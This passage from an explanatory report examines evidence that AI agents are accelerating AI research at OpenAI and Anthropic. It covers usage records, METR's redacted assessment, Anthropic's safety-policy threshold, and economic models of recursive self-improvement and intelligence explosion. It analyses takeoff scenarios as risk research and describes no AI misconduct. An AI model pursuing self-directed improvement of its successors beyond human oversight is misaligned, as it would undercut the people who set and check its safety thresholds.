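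METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the experiment had developed a selection problem. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of doing them by hand, so the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. This reluctance makes such a trial very hard to run inside an AI company, where the staff use agents all day. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have run one, and their published figures come from records and surveys instead.

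### OpenAI's usage records

At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile of use was using more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI presumably pays much less than those prices, but it could have used the computing power for customers or experiments, so it evidently values its researchers' use of agents highly.

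OpenAI's best-known figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek calculates that this is 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, counting all the agents that researchers start and all the further agents those start. Until June, total agent running time was lower than the hours people worked. Because the figure measures running time, an agent that spends six hours on a dead end adds as much to it as one that spends six hours finding a serious bug. The ratio would also rise if researchers became less careful about what they asked for.

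The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI says the increase is correlated with adoption of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its available computing power has grown significantly. More chips would have allowed more experiments even if everyone still wrote their own code. Making it easier to produce code may also lead people to run experiments they would once have thought through and dropped, in which case the count would rise faster than the number of useful results.

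An unplanned test in August gives some indication of whether chips or code were in shorter supply. OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and over the following week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by using more chips for other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments to run. If that is normal, an agent that writes experiments faster mostly lengthens the wait for chips, and the gain has to come from better experiments or from code that wastes less computing. This is weak evidence, however, because it covers one week at one company and some of the replacement work may have had little value.

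OpenAI's most convincing observation may be the decline in researchers' requests to colleagues for help. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. Agents seem to have removed a real delay here, and nobody had a reason to skip office hours just to make the agents look useful. But fixing broken experiments is research engineering, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the research process.

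OpenAI thinks that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures. It gives no estimate of how much faster its models are improving.

### Code and output at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase as of May, up from a few percent when Claude Code came out in February 2025 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

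Anthropic says the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Language models also tend to write more lines than a person would for the same job. The figure leaves out the time people spend reviewing the code, and some of the code is for work that wasn't worth doing before. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people at length. The staff estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as convenient internal tools and exploratory projects. That work has some value, but less than saving the same number of hours on a job that had to be done anyway.

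Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect research as a whole. He thinks the researchers could plausibly be getting about 2.75 times as much done. In one version of his model, Claude makes coding at least 23 times as fast, and researchers spend most of the time they save on other work that still slows them down. In another, the speed-up in coding is much smaller, but code can replace so much other work that researchers now spend nearly all their time coding. Code volume alone isn't enough to determine which version is more accurate. Kwa presents the model as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree with it.

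In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, according to Gaugr's summary of the essay. Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that this estimate and the code figures point in the same direction.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic's staff poll used and how long people spent answering it. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, would also like Anthropic to say so if it considers the poll a low-effort exercise, and to share what senior people such as Jared Kaplan believe the speed-up to be. These are fair requests. The wording matters because "four times as much output" could mean four times as many finished tasks, the same tasks in a quarter of the time, or four times the value to the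 company. Someone who now finishes many small chores quickly could honestly answer "four" for the number of tasks and "one and a half" for the value.

METR had already criticized a different staff survey, which Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even a respectable sample of 130 won't produce an accurate estimate if most respondents misjudge in the same direction, as the programmers in the 2025 trial did.

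The poll's fourfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's estimate, a month earlier, of a 15 to 20 percent speed-up. Mythos Preview was stronger than the models he had in mind, and he was estimating the company's progress rather than each person's output. Even so, the gap is so large that at least one of the figures must be a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic was progressing that spring.

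### The work that Claude "leads"

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, a figure that doesn't depend on counting lines of code. Anthropic intends to update its measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as the first of three kinds of measurement. It is meant to show how far AI, rather than people, is building the next version of itself. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents' actions and how the company divides its computing power.

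The 26 percent figure is a better measure of automation than the 80 percent of code that Claude writes. Claude can write every line of a program while a person decides what the program is for, checks it at each stage and says when it is finished, and few people would say Claude had led that work. The lower figure also fits the pattern in which models do well at execution and people keep most of the decisions.

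The 26 percent figure also depends heavily on definitions. Someone has to decide who leads when a researcher sets a goal in one sentence and Claude works on it for two days, and how much each piece of work counts. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but mostly short ones, it might have led only a tenth of the work by hours and even less by importance. For the same reason, leading 26 percent of the work doesn't mean leading 26 percent of the research directions.

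Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping with the work that people still lead, or doing more or better work than people would have done in its place.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

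METR instead examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but provided free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

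Anthropic showed METR far more than outsiders normally see. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up, forecasts for a future model and "training compute in each domain". The last item seems to be a breakdown of training effort, which no company publishes. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

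METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that old and new models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. A doubling of that rate would mean, for example, that an index that had been rising by 10 points a year now rises by 20.

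| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only chance variation within one analysis. The range in the third row covers the choice of analysis, and its lower end is close to no acceleration. METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error.

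Mowshowitz argues that, judging by public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Including internal models makes that view hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Anyone who follows only released models would therefore have weaker evidence of acceleration than METR had.

A more basic limitation is that the index's tasks are well specified. AP (2026) left out this condition when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Companies can train directly on work that is easy to score, and they have been buying and building more and more tasks for that purpose. If Anthropic had put much more of its effort into such tasks after October 2025, the index would have risen faster even if the company's researchers were no quicker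 and its models' judgment hadn't improved. METR used its interviews and internal data partly to check for explanations like this one, but the public can't follow most of that reasoning.

### Redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended heavily on it, and could also state its highest-level conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

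Readers can see METR's conclusion but only part of the evidence for it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the index is only the case it was allowed to make, and that the redacted material supports a stronger one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. The missing pages probably add evidence without settling the question. They include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

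Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that details of its research process could speed up a rival, is weak evidence that it sees coding agents as more than a product. A company that saw them only as a product would have less reason to worry about this, but most companies protect their methods, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It thinks other factors probably did more than AI to start the acceleration in late 2025.

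When Anthropic began urging its staff to use coding models for research in early 2025, the gain in research speed was still mostly a hope. That gain now seems real, so speeding up research is a stronger reason for a company to keep investing in coding, whatever first led it to invest.

Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). He distinguishes the computing power used to train a finished model from the computing power used for experiments. Researchers who have ideas faster need more chips to test them, so a company has good reason to buy more chips when its staff become more productive. After including the growth in research computing that he expects Anthropic chose, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. METR's point about training compute doesn't directly answer this argument, because a company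 can double its experiments without enlarging its final training run.

Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then the extra progress needed both the chips and the AI, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The dispute still matters for policy. Tadepalli argues that his result favors restricting computing power for research, but such restrictions would do less if AI labor were responsible for nearly all of the gain. His argument also depends on how much research computing Anthropic added, which he infers from the company's incentives.

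Bottlenecks of this kind may explain why Anthropic's measures disagree so much. The baselines also differ.

| Measure at Anthropic | What it measures | Figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Code volume | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff poll | People's own estimate of their output | 4 times | Working with no AI |
| AECI | Model progress on well-specified tasks | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

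The fall from 8 to 4 to 1.9 is roughly what we would expect if only part of the gain at each step carried over to the next. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which research labor counts for slightly more than computing power. In that model, four times as much labor with the same number of chips gives about 2.1 times the progress, which is close to METR's estimate. However, the agreement could easily be a coincidence, since the 4 comes from a poll that may be badly inflated and Anthropic's supply of chips has not stayed constant.

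According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people. The result is somewhat more credible because many of those who had studied the problem most closely had expected a smaller number, so they were not simply confirming what they already thought.

### Anthropic's threshold

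Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that this is due to AI doing research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

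In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but short of a doubling. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate of just below 2x, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2x. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

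In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a rule with a sharp threshold at 2 depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it, which in August was Anthropic.

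In early November, the company said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR released its assessment, the company said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

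From her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thinks progress is already fast enough to have crossed the policy's threshold. She works at METR, but she didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version. She and Anthropic agree that the threshold applies, because the policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, but they disagree about whether the doubling has already happened. Anthropic's position is harder for outsiders to check because it relies on forecasts the company shared only in confidence.

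Anthropic had reasons both to claim it had met the threshold and to avoid claiming it. A week after the company said it had, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, and investors may well pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own development. But meeting a safety threshold invites regulation and requires the company to explain its safeguards, and companies can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus. The legal risk probably made Anthropic more careful here than in an essay on its website. It also gave the company a reason to disclose the threshold as soon as it seemed likely to apply, even if its current models hadn't clearly reached it.

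## Models and forecasts of how fast AI progress could become

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to. This could be an early stage of a much larger acceleration, or the pace could level off because AI may already have taken over most of the research it can do well. Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out which is more likely. Their answers depend on how much of the research AI can do, how quickly good ideas become harder to find, and whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

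### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law gives a simple estimate of what a company gains if AI masters research engineering before other work. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. If a project used to take one unit of time, the part AI can't help with still takes 1 − *p*, and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. So

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

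Suppose that coding and running experiments take 80 percent of a research project's time, and that agents do this work 50 times as fast. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.216 of its original time, so research goes about 4.6 times as fast. If agents can do 95 percent of the work with the same 50-fold speedup, the project takes 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069 of its original time, and research goes about 14.5 times as fast.

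| Share of work sped up | 5 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 500 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 4.2 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 4.8 | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |

A company whose agents do 80 percent of the work 50 times as fast as people gains almost nothing from making them ten times faster still. Having them do 95 percent of the work instead would triple the pace of research. But when agents are only five times as fast as people, their speed limits research more, and even having them do 99 percent of the work makes research only 4.8 times as fast overall. So a company that wants faster research has good reason to start with coding skill, and a stronger reason to move on to research judgment as its agents improve.

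The formula treats *p* as fixed, though a better model can usually do more kinds of work. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI's boost to research starts at perhaps 20 percent, then grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold as AI takes over more tasks. By Amdahl's law, a thousandfold speed-up is possible only if people do at most a thousandth of the original work. Anyone who expects that speed-up must therefore believe AI will also become good at judgment and at any new tasks people take on.

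The formula also assumes that each step has to wait for the others. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, policy writer Dean Ball imagines a counterexample, a company with 1,000 researchers where 800 look for small gains within current methods and 200 look for new methods. The 800 can make the next model cheaper to train without waiting for the 200. If AI multiplied only the efforts of the 800, the company could still progress much faster until the small gains ran out.

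### How quickly the good ideas run out

Ball starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that a company's discoveries make its computing power about four times as effective each year, which Ball writes as 400 percent. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring 4,000 percent a year. Ball thinks this is unlikely because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical improvements. Automated researchers might then only double the rate, to 800 percent, or raise it by a fifth, to 480 percent. In his most pessimistic case, the company just finds the same improvements sooner.

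Economists have a standard way to model this. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labor. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. Once AI can do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, but progress slows if β is larger, even though the research force keeps growing. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β.

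*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a case using estimates of *r* based on historical data from three fields of AI research. Its coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.

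If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The 17 months start only once AI has taken over all of the research, and the calculation assumes that nothing else slows progress.

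The average of 1.40 for λ is oddly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most such models assume that a doubling less than doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, the 17 months would become about 23. A more serious problem is that *r* may not be above 1, since its 90 percent range extends below 1 in two of the three fields. The data also come from years when companies were adding chips very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, and including them would raise *r*.

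A rougher way to estimate the returns to research is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which implies that progress would accelerate after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), assumes that both have been tripling each year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. Neither figure is precise enough to establish whether the true ratio is above or below 1.

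Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration. It gives higher chances for two slower processes, about 65 percent for AI improving chip technology and about 80 percent for AI helping to produce more chips. An acceleration that depends on chip factories would give people outside AI companies more time to notice it.

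### When AI can do only part of the research

Most of these calculations start from the point when AI can already do everything. Companies are still well short of that, so a model that allows for partial automation is more useful for judging a strategy that starts with research engineering. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents such a model. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

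In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a company gets from each chip. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. The slower of the two limits overall progress, so progress can accelerate without extra chips or staff only if both improve fast enough.

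He estimates a return to research for each, on a scale where anything above 1 is enough. The return is 3.45 for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he runs the model many times with inputs drawn from these ranges, 49 percent of the runs produce a self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains accelerate, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

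This result counts against the idea that research judgment is the main obstacle to a takeoff. It suggests that AI's range of abilities is growing fast enough, and that the cost of running AI is the bigger concern. But Tadepalli infers the growth in capability from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's tasks are software and research tasks that somebody has defined and can score. If the hard part of research is choosing the task, the time horizon could double every few months without AI learning to do that part, and his figure for capability would be too high.

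Research engineering can also directly improve efficiency. A company can run more AI researchers on the same chips by rewriting its kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations, to run faster. Models can practice this almost without limit because the running time serves as the score. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already using half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. They expect AI to produce temporary "growth spurts" by improving whatever is easiest to verify. If two necessary processes each use 50 units of computing and AI reduces one of them almost to nothing, the total quickly falls from 100 to about 50, then stays there until AI can improve the other process as well.

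Their main calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people only if a one-point gain in a company's models increased its research output by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

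The actual gain in researcher productivity seems to be lower than 15 percent per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and had no effect in February 2025, the gain averages about 9 percent per point. If AI only doubles their productivity, the average is about 4 percent. For the average to be 15 percent, AI would have to make researchers more than nine times as productive.

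This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up, because Anthropic keeps adding chips and staff, while Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if it stopped adding them. They also think the gain per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 may be too low for the newest models. Their 15 percent threshold depends on an estimate of research effort that may be out of date. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than software is improving, the returns to research are lower than they assumed, and the threshold is too low.

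### Can thinking replace chips?

In his April 2025 interview with Patel, Mark Zuckerberg said that the people who improve how Meta ranks ads already had more good ideas than they had the computing power or users to test. Meta has billions of users, but each test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of them to give a clear result. More ideas from an AI would therefore help only if they were better than the ones Meta's best people were already choosing to test.

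Language-model experiments need chips rather than millions of users, and researchers at OpenAI seem to have had plenty of experiments waiting for chips. Better judgment could help more than faster coding, because a researcher who can predict which experiments will fail gets more out of the same chips. This is another reason a company intent on automating research has to automate more than research engineering.

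Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which is how readily companies can replace one with the other. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the elasticity is above 1, a company with a fixed number of chips can keep speeding up research by adding labor. If it is below 1, extra labor helps less and less, and the number of chips caps research effort.

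Their first estimate is 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Their second is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

The two estimates use the same 27 data points but differ in what counts as an experiment. The first is based on total research computing. The second assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the largest current models, so each one needs more computing as those models grow. Better algorithms don't solve this, because they reduce the computing needed for the experiments and for the full-size training run by the same proportion. If the second estimate is right, software alone could produce an explosion only if each discovery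 made the next one so much easier that human researchers would have caused an explosion anyway. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that each company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, which would mean that everything else used about nine times as much. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

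Knowing how well small experiments predict the results of large ones would help. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but some improvements, including the transformer, help large models far more than small ones. Chan and colleagues think further research might improve the extrapolation. If AI did that research successfully, it would ease a limit on its own progress, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would be too pessimistic.

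### Crowding and waiting

An AI company could run millions of automated researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens per day (tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). On a test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate also depends on a model as good as an expert costing no more to run than today's models.

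In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell doubts that a company could use so many AI researchers at once. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to try something, see the result and try again. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful things to do, and copies of the same model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

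In the usual equations, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a company has a thousand or a billion. Trammell adds a limit on how many can work together productively, which better coordination tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or automation permanently raises the pace of research without accelerating it further. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to see when they start to duplicate each other's work.

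*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how long each round of AI improvement takes. Several models predict a singularity, meaning that AI quality rises toward infinity by a certain date. Few people expect this literally, but it matters for how abrupt the change would be. Ord shows that a singularity can't happen unless the time per round shrinks toward zero. Suppose each new model takes three months to build, and successive models are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as good as the one before. After a year, the newest is 1,024 times as good as the original, but people still have three months between models.

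Large training runs can take three months or more, so waiting for them can slow progress. A company could shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but it is unclear how far this can go. Ord's argument therefore weakens the case for the most sudden takeoffs, but less sudden ones could still be dangerous.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

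Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made one of the boldest forecasts in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*. He put the chance at 60 percent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He called this a reluctant view and didn't expect such a system in 2026. He pointed out that in 2022 the best models could handle tasks that took a person about 30 seconds, and by early 2026 tasks that took around 12 hours.

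Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas. He thinks it may not have to, because most progress in AI is engineering, a reason Anthropic also gave a month later. His evidence is more mixed than his forecast. On PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents further train small models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent in the spring of 2026, against 51 percent for versions produced by human teams. The agents' result is impressive, but it is about half the human score, even though the task has clear scores and requires no new ideas.

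Clark's forecast also does not imply that progress will become much faster. An AI that builds its successor unaided would remove the limit that human work sets under Amdahl's law, but it would still need chips for experiments and months for training, and the successor might be only slightly better. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction tournaments, how likely the growth rate of effective computing power was to triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the superforecasters 8 percent. Those forecasts were made before most of the rise in the use of agents for research, so they are probably too low now. They also answer a different question from Clark's, since someone could consistently expect AI to build its successor by 2028 and doubt that the growth rate will triple.

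Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls this middle position "lossy self-improvement". He expects AI to help build better AI but to lose part of the gain to friction each time. Ball is also in the middle. He expects progress to speed up but points out that the public might hardly notice. He compares this to a car going past at 300 miles an hour, which looks to a bystander much like one going past at 200.

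Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first gets good at coding and then gradually takes over AI research. One researcher at a frontier company said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. But 15 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and many of these expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Eleven brought up limits on computing power.

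Most researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies have seen internal models and watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. They also chose to work there, and their employers depend on investors who want to hear about rapid progress. University researchers told Field and colleagues that skepticism is part of their culture and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some came through personal recommendations, so the results can't be generalized to the whole field. Still, participants who disagreed about an explosion often agreed that coding comes first.

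The experts at CSET's workshop split in much the same way, and Toner and colleagues give an example of why their views were hard to reconcile. Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Experts who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools, which they expected to be fixed soon.

### Why the wider economy might change late

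Suppose, for illustration, that AI research and other software work make up 5 percent of all work in an economy, and that AI does all of it instantly. By Amdahl's law, the economy as a whole would speed up by only about 5 percent. Inside an AI company, where almost all work is of this kind, the same models could speed up work tenfold. A takeoff that begins with research engineering could therefore be far along before most people notice much difference in their own jobs.

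Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback loop to keep running. Broad ones could lag if they depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. AI companies have plenty of records of their own research, but they know much less about how a hospital or a factory works. Toner and colleagues also note that in many fields even the best experts have to use trial and error. Clark illustrates Amdahl's law in the wider economy with a drug that an AI designs in an afternoon but that still has to go through a clinical trial.

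The companies' own choices could add to the delay. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One former company researcher reasoned that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computing to customers would be a waste. A start-up founder, by contrast, said that companies have to raise $20 billion every year and need growing sales to do it.

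In March 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that companies would probably automate much of the economy before they fully automated research, because researchers' jobs involve so many different skills that an AI able to do all of them could do most other jobs too. They expected most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy. This is a good argument against expecting a long period in which AI does all of AI research and hardly anything else. It is weaker against the current situation, in which AI seems to do a great deal of research engineering while people still make most of the important decisions.

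The wider economy may also affect the speed of AI progress, because sales pay for chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this second loop in its model. In a simple simulation, fully automated software research together with just 5 percent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. If that is roughly right, a research-led takeoff needs some change in the rest of the economy to keep going, but only a little. Companies that neglected their customers to focus on research could still run out of money for chips.

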